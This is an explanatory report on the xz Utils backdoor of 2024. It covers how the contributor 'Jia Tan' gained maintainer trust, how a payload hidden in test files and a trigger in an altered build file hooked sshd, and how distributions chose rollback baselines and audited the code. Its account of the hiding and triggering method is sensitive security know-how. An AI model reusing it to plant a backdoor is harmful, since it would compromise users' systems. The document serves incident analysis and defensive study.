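# The response to the xz Utils backdoor as a model for auditing a trusted contributor's work

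## xz Utils, its trusted contributor and the backdoor, 2021 to March 2024

The xz Utils backdoor was malicious code in two releases of xz Utils, a set of free data-compression programs included in most Linux systems. It let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on an affected computer over the network without logging in. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, disclosed it on 29 March 2024 in a message to a public security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). A contributor using the name Jia Tan had published both releases after doing useful work on the project for more than two years and becoming one of its two maintainers. No one has publicly identified the person or group behind the name. The project's AUTHORS file, which credits contributors, now attributes the backdoor to Jia Tan and "the team behind him".

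Linux distributors withdrew the two releases within days. Jia Tan's several hundred other changes, most of them apparently sound, remained in software that people continued to use.

### What xz Utils does and how its code reaches a computer

xz Utils shrinks files without losing any of their content, and restores them on demand. Lasse Collin, who was for most of its history the project's only maintainer, designed the file format with others between 2005 and 2008. According to Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, it brings files down to about 70% of the size that the older program gzip achieves. People can run xz as a command, but much of its use is indirect, through liblzma. This is a library, meaning a body of code that other programs load and call instead of containing their own version. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*,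 list some of the places where xz compression has ended up: dpkg and rpm, the tools that install software on the two main families of Linux systems, and the Linux kernel itself, which uses it to unpack its own image at start-up. A fault in liblzma can therefore reach programs whose authors never decided to use it.

Developers keep a project's source code in a repository, which stores its files and their full history. Each recorded change is a commit, with a named author and a date. The xz Utils repository uses Git, the most common tool for this, and since late 2022 its main public copy has been on GitHub, a commercial hosting site. A maintainer has the authority to accept changes into the project and publish its releases. Anyone else proposes a change by emailing a patch or opening a "pull request" on GitHub, then waits for a maintainer to merge it.

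To release a new version, a maintainer gives the code a version number and publishes a release tarball, a packaged archive of the source files. A cryptographic signature shows whose key signed it. The tarball often differs from the repository. Like a lot of older Unix software, xz uses a family of tools called Autotools to configure its build for each machine. These tools generate a long script named "configure" and supporting files, which projects usually include only in the tarball, as Cox explains in a companion post, *The xz attack shell script*. Kekäläinen (2025), in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, compared the tarball of a later version, 5.8.1, with the repository and found dozens of files that were in only one of them, including a configure script of more than 26,000 lines.

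Most people who run xz get it from a distribution, an organisation such as Debian or Fedora that collects software from thousands of projects, builds it and ships it as an operating system. Developers call the project that writes the software "upstream", and everyone who packages it, builds on it or runs it "downstream". A new version moves downstream in stages. Jia Tan released xz 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024, and according to Cox it entered Debian's "unstable" collection, where developers try out new packages, two days later. Debian's package tracker shows that it moved to "testing" on 5 March. It never reached "stable", the version that Debian recommends for ordinary use.

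### From first patch to maintainer

Jia Tan first wrote to the xz developers' mailing list on 29 October 2021, sending a trivial patch that added a text-editor settings file. Another patch followed a month later, then more. Cox judges that they look fine even in retrospect. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address. Other chronologies put the first commit some weeks earlier or later, partly because Git records separate dates for when a change was written and when it was committed to the repository.

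That spring, other people began to complain about Collin. On 22 April 2022 a person using the name Jigar Kumar protested that a three-day-old patch from Jia Tan had not been merged. "Patches spend years on this mailing list", Kumar wrote, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. In May a person using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anybody still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for the slow replies and said that Jia Tan had been helping off the list and might take on a bigger role. Kumar answered on 7 June that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. The next day Collin wrote that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his work, and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens professed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand one of the two versions to somebody else. Kumar then publicly asked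 Jia Tan why they could not commit the patch themselves. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

Whoever ran Jia Tan probably also invented Kumar and Ens. The journalist Brian Krebs observed, as Cox reports, that many of the email addresses in the affair appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data leaked in security breaches. This evidence is circumstantial, and *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025), which examined the project's email and GitHub records, found no direct link between the accounts. Collin was already relying on Jia Tan's help when he wrote in May, before the harshest emails arrived, so the pressure campaign may have hastened a handover that would have come anyway.

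Authority then passed to Jia Tan in small steps over about sixteen months. The dates below are Cox's.

| Date | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|
| 27 September 2022 | A public role in planning: Jia Tan announces what release 5.4.0 will contain |
| 28 October 2022 | Membership of the project's organisation account on GitHub |
| 30 November 2022 | A share of the project's address for bug reports, which had been Collin's alone |
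| 30 December 2022 (at the latest) | Commit access: Jia Tan merges a batch of changes directly |
| 18 March 2023 | Release work, beginning with version 5.4.2 |
| 20 March 2023 | Bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software |
| 19 January 2024 | Control of the project's home page, after its move to GitHub's web hosting |

Some of these dates are open to dispute. Przymus and Durieux say that Jia Tan created the GitHub organisation and repository on 12 December 2022 and made a first release the next day, three months before Cox's date. For releases, the signature on the tarball is firmer evidence than either chronology. In *XZ Utils backdoor* (2024), a page of facts about the incident, Collin stated that Jia Tan created and signed the 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 tarballs, and that he himself made every tarball that has his signature. According to the page, Jia Tan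 had access to what was on GitHub, including the web address xz.tukaani.org, but Collin kept control of the older main site, tukaani.org, and the copies of the repositories there.

Jia Tan's standing in xz also counted in other projects. Lins and colleagues describe how this worked at OSS-Fuzz, which feeds programs large amounts of malformed input to expose errors. Collin personally confirmed the change of contact to Jia Tan in March 2023. In July Jia Tan asked Google to disable ifunc in its test builds of xz. Ifunc lets a program choose between several versions of a function as it starts up. An automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact with a record of commits to xz, and it was quickly approved. A newcomer called Hans Jansen had offered the patches that added ifunc to xz only weeks before the request, and the backdoor later depended on ifunc.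 However, ifunc did have compatibility problems with the testing tools, and Cox allows that the request may have been innocuous on its own. Przymus and Durieux likewise leave open whether Jansen's patches were a genuine improvement or part of the plan.

### The size of the contribution

Published counts of Jia Tan's work differ because they measure different things. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports over 500 patches across several GitHub projects. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, counted only the xz repository and found that Jia Tan wrote 17.38% of its 2,854 commits, or about 500. Nealon's figure is more useful for reviewing the work because it covers one repository and one kind of record. It probably understates Jia Tan's share at the time of the discovery, because Nealon gathered the data about a year later,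 after the clean-up and other new work had added to the total.

Even an exact count of commits would not fully separate Jia Tan's work from Collin's. Collin's Tukaani review notes (2024), a commit-by-commit commentary on Jia Tan's period, mention a commit that Jia Tan made under Collin's name, by agreement, because Collin had done much of the work. A large change to the decoder was under Jia Tan's name but included Collin's edits. Collin saw no sign that anyone had forged authorship.

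Most of Jia Tan's work was mundane. Przymus and Durieux classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translation than source code. Jia Tan wrote code mainly in 2022, took over much of the routine upkeep in 2023 (translations, the build system, automated tests, answering users) and returned to code in early 2024. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches reasonably well, even complicated ones. Przymus and Durieux think that Jia Tan had help from grammar checkers and automatic translation, and they expect large language models to make it even easier to earn credibility this way. They count eight malicious commits, about one in sixty of the commits in Nealon's total.

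To test whether Jia Tan's behavior looked suspicious at the time, Nealon searched the records of xz and 19 other projects for relatively new contributors who had merged their own pull requests without review. The search found four people, including Jia Tan, who had done so 24 times, starting ten months after their first commit. The other three turned out to be legitimate, and one of them had merged 43 unreviewed requests, starting two months after arriving. Jia Tan's behavior was therefore unusual, but some honest, energetic newcomers behaved the same way.

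### A backdoor in two parts

The backdoor consisted of a payload and a trigger, and each was useless without the other.

The payload was in the repository, disguised as test data. Developers of a compression library need sample files, some of them deliberately damaged, to test how it handles them. The xz repository had a directory of these. A note there, written long before Jia Tan arrived, said that the developers had made many of the files by hand, byte by byte, so no more readable source for them existed. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added more files, including one that contained a scrambled script and another that contained scrambled machine code.

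The trigger was a short addition to a build file called build-to-host.m4. The standard version of this file is a harmless part of the GNU project's build tools. Jia Tan put an altered copy in the tarballs for 5.6.0, published on 24 February, and 5.6.1, published on 9 March, but never in the repository. When someone built xz from one of these tarballs, the altered file unpacked the script from the test data, the script extracted the machine code, and the build linked that code into liblzma. Freund found that this happened only on a 64-bit x86 Linux system with the usual GNU compiler and linker, and only when the build was part of making a Debian or Red Hat style package. Someone who compiled xz by hand to investigate a problem would have got a clean library, which Freund thought was probably the intention.

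The backdoor targeted sshd, the server program that lets administrators log in to a computer remotely. sshd does not itself use liblzma, the xz compression library. But Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, once it is running, and the systemd library that handles the notification loaded liblzma. Once inside the sshd process, the malicious code replaced a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key. According to Lins and colleagues, if the connecting computer presented a certificate made with the attacker's private key, the code took a command out of the certificate and ran it before any login had taken place. sshd was not exposed to the attack on distributions that do not modify it in this way, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo.

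### Why reading the repository was not enough

In early March 2024 the xz repository contained malicious code but no working backdoor, so a careful person who read every file would not have found one. Malka, who has written about the case from the point of view of the distribution NixOS, writes that the code is inactive in the repository and enters the library only when someone builds from the tarball. Collin later relied on this fact when the project kept the eight malicious commits in its history instead of rewriting it, since the files do nothing without the trigger.

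The attack left traces, but each had an innocent explanation. In February 2024 a commit told Git to ignore any file named build-to-host.m4. Lins and colleagues call this an essential preparatory step because it kept the altered file out of the repository. Collin, in his notes, calls the same change correct because the standard tools create a file of that name when preparing a release, and projects do not normally store it. Both descriptions are accurate, which made the commit hard to recognize as part of an attack.

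The test files were a somewhat better clue. Freund remarked that no test in 5.6.0 used them, and Kekäläinen thinks that another xz developer, though probably nobody else, might have wondered why test data had arrived without test code. But according to Collin's notes, the project's test script automatically picks up the sample files in that directory, so a new file needs no new code.

Comparing the tarball with the repository would have revealed the altered file, along with dozens of legitimate ones. Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, examined the package in 2025 and concluded that a diligent packager who followed good practice could not reasonably have caught the backdoor on import. It was normal for a new Autotools file to appear, and such files contain so many nested commands that the malicious lines hardly stand out. The only oddity was the file's serial number, which was 30, while copies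 in other Debian packages had numbers such as 3 or 5.

In April 2024, a developer who signed as Adrian (2024) posted the altered file to a Debian mailing list. He challenged readers to find the malicious part without looking at anyone else's description, and asked whether they would have noticed it without knowing that something was there. He was replying to a suggestion that distributions should discard pre-generated build files and make their own. Debian had regenerated those files when it built the backdoored packages, but this did not help because the altered file was one of the inputs.

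LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* asked why projects ship tarballs with contents missing from their repositories, why distributors build from them, and what reproducible builds could contribute. A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets bit-for-bit identical output. Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the backdoor, since two people building from the same bad tarball would have gotten the same output. The discrepancy appears only when someone compares a build from the tarball with a build from the repository.

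### How Freund found it

The first signs of trouble were technical faults, which Jia Tan handled as a conscientious maintainer would. Gentoo users reported crashes in 5.6.0 on the day of its release. These seem to have come from a real bug in the ifunc code, which Jia Tan fixed. On 4 March, Red Hat's distributions began to see errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor caused these errors. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a fake fix as a distraction, and a day later fixed the errors by updating the two test files. Jia Tan explained the update by saying that the original files had come from random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

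There may also have been a deadline. On 29 February a systemd developer had proposed, for unrelated reasons, that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributions adopted it, the backdoor would have lost its route into sshd. Requests to upgrade multiplied later that month. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March to ask Debian to take 5.6.1, with support from other names that nobody has been able to find elsewhere. Three days later Jia Tan, introducing themselves as one of the upstream maintainers, filed a Launchpad request, *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, asking Ubuntu to do the same. The request described 5.6.1 as a bugfix release and cited the Valgrind errors as a reason to adopt it.

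Freund found the backdoor by accident. He was using Debian's unstable version and noticed over some weeks that remote logins took more processor time than they should. He had also seen Valgrind errors involving liblzma. He timed a login attempt that was bound to fail, and it took about 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 with the new one. He recorded which instructions the processor executed in each case and traced the delay to code in liblzma that searched tables of function names, which a compression library has no reason to do during a login. He first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then he found the extra code in the project's own tarball.

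Freund wrote to Debian's security team, and then to a private list where distributors share news of vulnerabilities. He did not tell the xz project, because it appeared to be involved. Debian withdrew 5.6.1 on 28 March, and Freund published his message the next morning.

No audit or review process caught the backdoor. Collin was working on xz throughout those weeks and missed it, along with a stray full stop that disabled one of the program's own security features. Packagers at Debian and Fedora accepted the releases without noticing anything, and Google's automated tests did not flag the backdoor. Przymus and Durieux attribute the discovery partly to luck. Kekäläinen guesses that without the half-second delay the backdoor would have lasted for months or years, and it is hard to identify a safeguard then in place that would have caught it sooner. As far as Przymus and Durieux could establish,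 nobody had used it.

### What people did not know on 29 March 2024

In his message, Freund explained how the malicious code got into liblzma, but he had not yet analysed what it checked for during a login, and he warned that much of his account rested on observation rather than full analysis. He wrote that the committer was either directly involved or the victim of a severe compromise of their own system. He thought the second less likely because the same person had been discussing the "fixes" on several mailing lists. If someone had hijacked an honest maintainer's account, only the most recent work was in doubt, but if Jia Tan was the attacker, all of Jia Tan's work since October 2021 was.

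Replies arrived within the hour, and one asked whether any release before 5.6.0 was safe to use. Anthony Liguori (2024) answered that he would trust nothing from the project's site, including older tarballs, because the attacker clearly had the signing key and could have altered those tarballs. Collin later stated that Jia Tan had never had access to the main site and that the two maintainers signed their own releases, which contradicts much of Liguori's answer. But nobody outside the project could be sure of this that day, and GitHub had suspended both Collin's and Jia Tan's accounts.

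A few hours after Freund's post, Ivan Delalande (2024) hoped that recent Linux kernel patches involving the same person would get extra scrutiny. Debian had already returned to an earlier version of xz Utils when a developer, in *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, called that step an emergency stopgap. He wrote that the team did not know everything the payload did, or whether Jia Tan had put earlier stages of a backdoor into the versions they were now treating as safe.

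## Withdrawing the releases and deciding how far back to go

Distributors withdrew the bad releases before they could tell anyone why. Sebastian Siewior uploaded 5.6.1 to Debian's unstable collection late on the evening of 27 March 2024. About 17 hours later, Salvatore Bonaccorso of Debian's security team replaced it with the code of version 5.4.5. The package changelog marks his upload as critical but gives no reason (Debian, 2025). That night Gentoo masked every version from 5.6.0 upward, which stopped its package manager from installing them. Gentoo told its users only that developers were investigating a serious bug and that users should downgrade as soon as possible (Sam James, 2024, *=app-arch/xz-utils-5.6.0, =app-arch/xz-utils-5.6.1*).

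The secrecy puzzled people outside the private list. Adrien Nader (2024), in *[Bug 2059417] Re*, was looking at Jia Tan's request that Ubuntu adopt 5.6.1. On the morning of 29 March, hours before Freund's public message, Nader noticed that Debian had gone back to 5.4.5, so Ubuntu's own 5.6.0 no longer matched it, and promised to investigate. That evening, Daniel Richard G. (2024), in *[Bug 2059417] Re*, pasted Debian's advisory, which explained the change, into the same discussion. Ubuntu closed the request as "Won't Fix".

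Bonaccorso (2024), in *[SECURITY] [DSA 5649-1] xz-utils security update*, wrote that no stable version of Debian was known to be affected. He listed every package from 5.5.1alpha up to 5.6.1 as compromised. This range was wider than the two releases now known to contain the backdoor, because Debian had received 5.5.1alpha at the start of February and Jia Tan added the malicious test files only on 23 February. Debian included the earlier test versions when the payload had not yet been analysed.

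### Debian's stopgap and its version number

Debian called the replacement package 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1 because its tools do not normally replace an installed package with a lower-numbered one. If Debian had published the old code as 5.4.5, computers that had 5.6.1 would have stayed on 5.6.1. The new name sorts just above 5.6.1, so those computers installed the old code as an ordinary update. It also sorts below 5.6.2, which left room for a clean release to replace it later. The package reached Debian's testing collection on 29 March, one day after the upload.

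The name misled some people. One commenter on Gentoo's bug report saw "5.6.1" on Debian's website and at first overlooked the rest of it. Gentoo had a similar problem because outsiders could see 5.6.1 in its repository without realising it was masked. James deleted it on 30 March to avoid confusion, although this made no difference to Gentoo users.

According to the same commenter, Alpine Linux, another distribution, stayed with 5.6.1 but built it from an archive of the repository instead of the release tarball. This removed the trigger and so disabled the known backdoor, but left the inert payload and everything else that Jia Tan had written in place.

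Debian chose 5.4.5 because it was the last version in unstable before the 5.6 series, so a working package already existed, and because it came before the known payload. But the revert was only a stopgap, and the team had not established that 5.4.5 was safe. That version was also one of Jia Tan's releases. The commit log kept by DragonFly BSD (2023) shows that Jia Tan changed the version number on 31 October 2023 and wrote the release notes the next day. Jia Tan also signed the tarball.

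### The candidate baselines

A baseline is the last version that people trust enough to return to or compare against. In the days after the disclosure, people suggested or used several baselines, which contained different amounts of Jia Tan's work.

| Version | Date | Jia Tan's part | Who used or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4.5 | November 2023 | Wrote many of the commits, prepared the release and signed the tarball | Debian unstable and testing |
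| 5.4.2 | March 2023 | Wrote commits and tagged the release in Git; Collin made and signed the tarball | Gentoo |
| 5.4.1 | January 2023 | Wrote commits and release notes; Collin set the version number | Already in Debian stable |
| 5.3.1 | Before Jia Tan's first commit | None | Joey Hess |
| 5.2.5 | 2020 | None | Already in CPython and an older Debian release |

A malicious maintainer could have put something into a tarball that was not in the repository, as happened with 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Gentoo's choice dealt mainly with this risk. Hess was concerned that the maintainer could also have hidden a flaw in an ordinary commit, which would then be in every later release no matter who packaged it.

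On the evening of 29 March, James was considering restoring the last release that Collin had signed. A commenter called this the only responsible option until someone had done a thorough review, because people who did not trust Jia Tan could not trust what Jia Tan had signed. James agreed and restored 5.4.2 less than two hours later. He called this "an abundance of caution" and wrote that he knew of no specific problem that required it.

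Another user objected that Jia Tan had created the Git tag for 5.4.2, which marks the commit that the release corresponds to. James answered that Gentoo's build recipe could check the tarball against Collin's key. That was a good answer for packaging, since Collin later said he had made every tarball he signed. But his signature doesn't show that he had found every flaw in the commits that went into the tarball, and by March 2023 Jia Tan had been able to add changes directly for more than two months.

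Gentoo could also partly answer Liguori's worry about altered older tarballs. It keeps checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, for each source archive it uses. The checksums for the restored 5.4.2 matched those Gentoo had recorded before it dropped that version. If someone had swapped the file after that, they would not have matched. James acknowledged that this check did not help if the malicious content was already there when Gentoo first recorded the checksum, and called this "the big challenge".

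Gentoo's formal advisory, *XZ utils* (2024), told users to install a version older than 5.6.0 or newer than 5.6.1, which would have allowed 5.4.6. But Gentoo's package list, *xz-utils*, masked every version from 5.4.3 onward, while stating that there was no evidence of malicious code in those releases. The two instructions are compatible because the advisory addressed the known backdoor, while the mask reflected distrust of the person who had signed the releases.

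Gentoo's move prompted Debian to reconsider. The developer who had described the revert as a stopgap suggested going back to 5.4.2, as Gentoo had, and had begun looking through the commits between 5.4.2 and 5.4.5. The team also considered 5.4.1, because Debian stable already had it. DragonFly BSD's */freebsd/contrib/xz/ChangeLog* (2023) shows that Collin set the version number for 5.4.1 on 11 January 2023, at most a few weeks after Jia Tan gained direct commit access. The release therefore contained little work that Jia Tan could have added without Collin's approval. It still included Jia Tan's commits from 2022, most of which had passed through Collin.

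Debian took neither option. Its changelog has no further upload until June, so unstable and testing stayed on 5.4.5 for eleven weeks.

### Joey Hess's case for going back to the beginning

Joey Hess, a former Debian developer, argued for a much deeper rollback in Debian bug report 1068024. A participant copied the opening message into the Gentoo discussion on 30 March. Hess counted at least 750 commits or other contributions by Jia Tan. About 700 of these were the commits that anyone had made since 7 January 2023, when Jia Tan merged a pull request and so appeared to have direct access. Hess included other people's commits because someone with direct access could have added changes under a forged name. His figure is therefore well above the roughly 500 commits that Nealon later found under Jia Tan's own name. Collin's later review found no sign of forgery, which makes 750 a cautious upper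 estimate.

Hess argued that the known backdoor might not be the only one, and that 5.4.5 still contained most of Jia Tan's commits. Hess pointed to two that showed Jia Tan analysing the security of xz in depth. Someone with that knowledge could have planted a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for its data. An attacker could then prepare a compressed file that took control of any program that opened it. Hess thought this would be stealthier and worse than the sshd backdoor, because an attacker could combine it with unrelated software releases for years.

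He therefore wanted Debian to return to a version from before Jia Tan's involvement, and suggested 5.3.1. He allowed that Debian could instead vet the early commits and return to a somewhat later point. But he thought any given commit from a known malicious contributor was almost certainly worth less than the risk of missing a subtle change in it.

This argument depends on how well reviewers can find a deliberately hidden flaw. Debian could keep the useful commits at little risk if reviewers usually find such flaws, but if they often miss them, each commit it keeps adds some risk that more reading won't remove. No review had been finished by 30 March, so there was no basis for an estimate, which favored Hess's position.

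His comparison is less convincing about what would be lost. He weighed the value of each commit against its danger, but a return to an old version removes everyone's later work along with Jia Tan's. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* quotes the release plan for 5.4.0 that Jia Tan posted in September 2022, which included a decoder that can use several processor cores at once. A version from before Jia Tan's involvement would not have had it. Other developers had meanwhile built their programs on newer versions of the library.

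James objected to version 5.3.1 because it was a development release, never meant for general use. The xz project gives development releases odd middle numbers and stable releases even ones. A distribution that wanted to go back that far would need a release from the 5.2 series.

Hess acknowledged that his proposal would undo security fixes. In April 2022, developers had fixed a flaw in how xzgrep, a tool for searching compressed files, handled maliciously chosen file names. Anyone returning to 5.3.1 would have to apply that fix again. This was a small obstacle for Debian, because Bonaccorso had already added the fix to its 5.2.5 package on 10 April 2022.

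Compatibility was harder to deal with. Many of liblzma's functions are versioned symbols, meaning they are labelled with the version that introduced them. If a program needs a function labelled 5.4 and finds only a 5.2 library, it may not start. Debian's changelog lists new symbols with 5.3.3alpha in October 2022 and another with 5.5.1alpha in January 2024. Returning to the 5.4 series therefore lost only the later addition, while returning to 5.2 lost both. James had done some checks on the step from 5.6 to 5.4, though not enough to satisfy himself, and called the step from 5.4 to 5.2 harder. During the emergency, a distribution would have had to find and rebuild every package that used the missing functions.

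### What an earlier or later baseline costs

Going back to an earlier baseline generally removes more of the flaws an attacker may have planted, but it also brings back accidental bugs that have since been fixed and breaks software that needs newer functions. For example, unpatched 5.2.5 still had the xzgrep bug, while 5.4.1 and all later versions had the fix.

Bugs found later show that newer versions do not always have fewer accidental flaws. In April 2025 Debian imported a fix for a memory error in the multi-threaded decoder. According to the release notes from XZ Utils (2026), the error affected versions 5.3.3alpha to 5.8.0. That range includes 5.4.1, 5.4.2 and 5.4.5 but not 5.2.5, which did not yet have the decoder. In March 2026 the project fixed another memory error, in a rarely used part of the library. It had been in every version since 5.0.0, so no baseline under discussion in 2024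 would have avoided it.

An old version also needs someone to maintain it. The XZ Utils project has put the 2026 fix into its 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6 branches but will not make new releases from them, so a distribution has to apply the fix itself. Debian does this routinely. As of December 2026, Debian's *xz-utils* lists patched packages of both 5.2.5 and 5.4.1 for its older releases. An old baseline was therefore practical for a distribution that was already maintaining other software of the same age, but much less so for a collection whose other packages were newer.

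The rollbacks followed this logic more than any estimate of how likely a second backdoor was. Debian and Gentoo each chose a version they had packaged before. CPython, the standard implementation of Python, did not have to roll back because it bundled xz 5.2.5.

### GitHub's suspension

GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and had disabled the whole xz repository by 01:29 UTC on 30 March. Visitors saw a notice that GitHub's staff had blocked access because of a violation of the terms of service (Larabel, 2024, *GitHub Disables The XZ Repository Following Today's Malicious Disclosure*).

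Suspending Jia Tan's account stopped a malicious maintainer from publishing another release or tampering with the project's records. Disabling the repository also cut off one source of the bad tarballs, which might have protected a packager who had not heard the news. It is hard to find anyone else who benefited, since the main distributors had already withdrawn the releases and the repository did not contain the trigger. In LWN, Jonathan Corbet wrote that the block only hindered analysis "while protecting nobody".

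The history was the main evidence, so losing access to it hindered analysis. Freund's message linked to individual commits, and the links stopped working just as people began to follow them. Analysts looked for copies and found that one mirror followed Collin's own server, not the GitHub repository that Jia Tan had been able to change. Collin's server still had the code, but it returned an error in web browsers, so only people who knew to copy the repository with Git could get it. A message archived by Openwall (2024) recommended Software Heritage, a project that tries to preserve all public source code together with its development history.

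The block also hindered people who wanted an old, safe version. A participant in *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor* was trying to build Python from source and needed xz 5.2.5, which came out before Jia Tan arrived. Both the GitHub repository and the download address at xz.tukaani.org, which GitHub also hosted, were offline.

Collin could keep working because he still had his own website and server. By the afternoon of 30 March he had published a statement there and committed a fix for the stray full stop that had disabled one of xz's security features. GitHub restored his account on 2 April, and on 9 April he announced that the repositories were back on GitHub.

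The interruption damaged some of the project's records. In *XZ Utils backdoor*, Collin wrote that GitHub closed all the project's open pull requests on 5 April and wrongly listed him as the person who had closed them. He tried to reopen them a week later, but GitHub closed them again. He had also continued work on the Java version of xz on his own server while the GitHub copy was unavailable. When he reconciled the two copies, he overwrote two of Jia Tan's commits because he had no copy of them. He described both commits as harmless, but the block, which was meant to contain the attack, had caused that repository to lose part of the attacker's record.

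Making the repository read-only, adding a clear warning, and removing the two bad tarballs from the download page would have stopped further changes and kept the history open to everyone who needed it.

### The clean release and Debian's return

On Fedora's development list, Kevin Kofler wrote that nobody could trust xz's developers any more and that someone should probably fork the project and continue it separately under new maintainers. Richard Jones of Red Hat reluctantly and partly agreed. In a reply that Jerry James (2024) quoted, Jones called every commit or release by Jia Tan or Hans Jansen suspect until proven otherwise. Chris Adams thought the same of anything else in the distribution that Jia Tan might have touched.

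Collin decided to clean the existing code. By 30 March he had said in an online chat that he would probably make a clean 5.6.2, according to a message of that date in Openwall's archive. He removed the malicious parts and examined the rest, which took him two months. According to his Tukaani review notes, he judged most of Jia Tan's commits sound and kept them.

There was some discussion about whether to abandon the 5.6 series, whose name people now associated with the backdoor, and go straight to 5.8.0. Collin thought it clearer to publish 5.6.2 as a clean-up step and leave planned improvements for 5.8.0. Users could then install a release whose main purpose was to remove the backdoor, without having to evaluate new features as well.

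Versions 5.6.2 and 5.4.7 came out on 29 May 2024, along with the first complete version of Collin's review notes. Version 5.4.7 was a clean release for people who had stayed on the 5.4 series. Collin signed both releases. He had renewed his key and removed Jia Tan's endorsing signature from it. Sam James, who had worked on the releases with him, rebuilt the tarballs independently, found only minor differences in dates, and encouraged others to repeat the check. The release process for 5.6.0 had not included such a comparison. Gentoo added both new versions that day and deleted its masked copy of 5.4.6. A month later it removed Jia Tan's signing key from its collection.

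Debian returned to the 5.6 series on 15 June, when Siewior, who had uploaded 5.6.1 in March, imported 5.6.2 and took over maintenance of the package. The new version reached testing on 23 June. The stopgap's version number, 5.6.1+really5.4.5, counts as higher than 5.6.0, so Debian's tools could treat it as providing the functions introduced in 5.6.0, although its older code lacked them. On 3 July Siewior raised the minimum version required for those functions to 5.6.2, so that a program that needed them could no longer be installed with the stopgap.

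Ubuntu never made the same return in version 24.04, the long-term release it was preparing when Freund found the backdoor. Ubuntu's *xz-utils* package page still lists the emergency rollback, 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1ubuntu0.2, for that release.

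## Reading every commit and checking every release

Collin wrote on his page about the incident, which Joost (2024) copied to a mailing list that April, that he wanted to be able to say he fully approved everything in the xz repository. He expected the review to take several days, but it lasted until the clean releases at the end of May, though according to *XZ Utils backdoor* he published a first draft of his notes on 15 April.

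### What the notes cover

The Tukaani notes cover December 2022 to March 2024 month by month, grouping changes by the date they entered the repository. This is roughly the period when Jia Tan could merge changes without going through Collin. It excludes most of the patches Jia Tan wrote in 2022, which Collin had read and applied himself. Those patches included much of Jia Tan's code, and the notes do not review them a second time.

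The project keeps several branches, or parallel versions of the code. New work goes into the master branch, and the maintainers copy, or "cherry-pick", selected commits from there to the stable branches for 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6. Collin checked that the copies were faithful, so if master was sound, the stable branches were too, and he needed to read each change only once.

For translations, he checked the finished files instead of each commit. He left trivial commits, such as spelling corrections in comments, out of the notes. He did not review the .github directory, which contains the settings for automated tests on GitHub and files such as the security policy. Users do not build xz from these files, so a flaw there would be less dangerous to them, although it could weaken the project's testing. Sam James later looked at the test settings. In a commit message reproduced in *Compare commits* (2024),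 a list of 203 commits leading up to version 5.6.2, he called them straightforward uses of GitHub's standard tools.

### The verdicts

About 95 entries in the notes begin with "OK", often with nothing after it. This count does not show what share of Jia Tan's work was sound, because one entry may cover a single commit or a long series. Collin also used weaker phrases, such as "OK enough" and "Likely OK". His judgements fall into roughly seven kinds.

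| Judgement | Example |
|---|---|
| Sound | A long series of documentation updates in February 2023 |
| Sound after corrections | Code from July 2023 that reduces memory use when xz would exceed a limit |
| Disliked but harmless | Additions to the library's public interface in March 2023, which Collin still considers useless |
| Honest bug | A copying error in the detection of the Clang compiler, April 2023 |
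| No longer relevant | The ifunc patches of June 2023, whose code the project has since removed |
| Part of the backdoor | Eight commits from January to March 2024 |
| Separate sabotage | One commit from February 2024, which disabled a security feature |

Seven of Collin's commits from May 2024 correct or tidy one change by Jia Tan, the memory code of July 2023. That code used the wrong type of integer in one place and "less than" where it should have used "less than or equal to". A reviewer who already distrusts the author could take either fault for a deliberate one. Collin explained that the comparison did no harm because the values are in bytes, so it could go wrong only if two large numbers matched exactly.

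Other code looked alarming but was correct. In October 2023 Jia Tan added an instruction that turns off a memory-error detector for part of the checksum code. This code reads memory in aligned blocks of 16 bytes, so it can read up to 15 bytes before the start or after the end of the data. It ignores the extra bytes, but the detector still reports an error. Collin called the instruction "obviously scary" but had introduced it himself in an earlier commit. He pointed out that the reads never cross into a memory page that the program may not access, and that the code is easy to check because it reads memory in only a few places.

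In January 2023 Jia Tan corrected a minor fault in how xz handles file name endings. The change had waited on a branch until Collin gave permission to merge it. It accidentally introduced another bug, which went unnoticed until Collin spotted it in November. The first repair was also slightly wrong, so the history contains several consecutive attempts, which he advised reviewers to read together.

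### The eight backdoor commits

Collin removed the backdoor on 9 April with one commit that undoes eight of Jia Tan's and changes nothing else. Their titles look like routine maintenance:

| Month in 2024 | Title |
|---|---|
| January | Tests: Add two RISC-V Filter test files |
| January | Tests: Use smaller dictionary size in RISC-V test files |
| February | Tests: Add a few test files |
| March | liblzma: Fix false Valgrind error report with GCC |
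| March | liblzma: Fix typos in crc32_fast.c and crc64_fast.c |
| March | Tests: Update RISC-V test files |
| March | Tests: Test --single-stream can decompress bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz |
| March | Tests: Update two test files |

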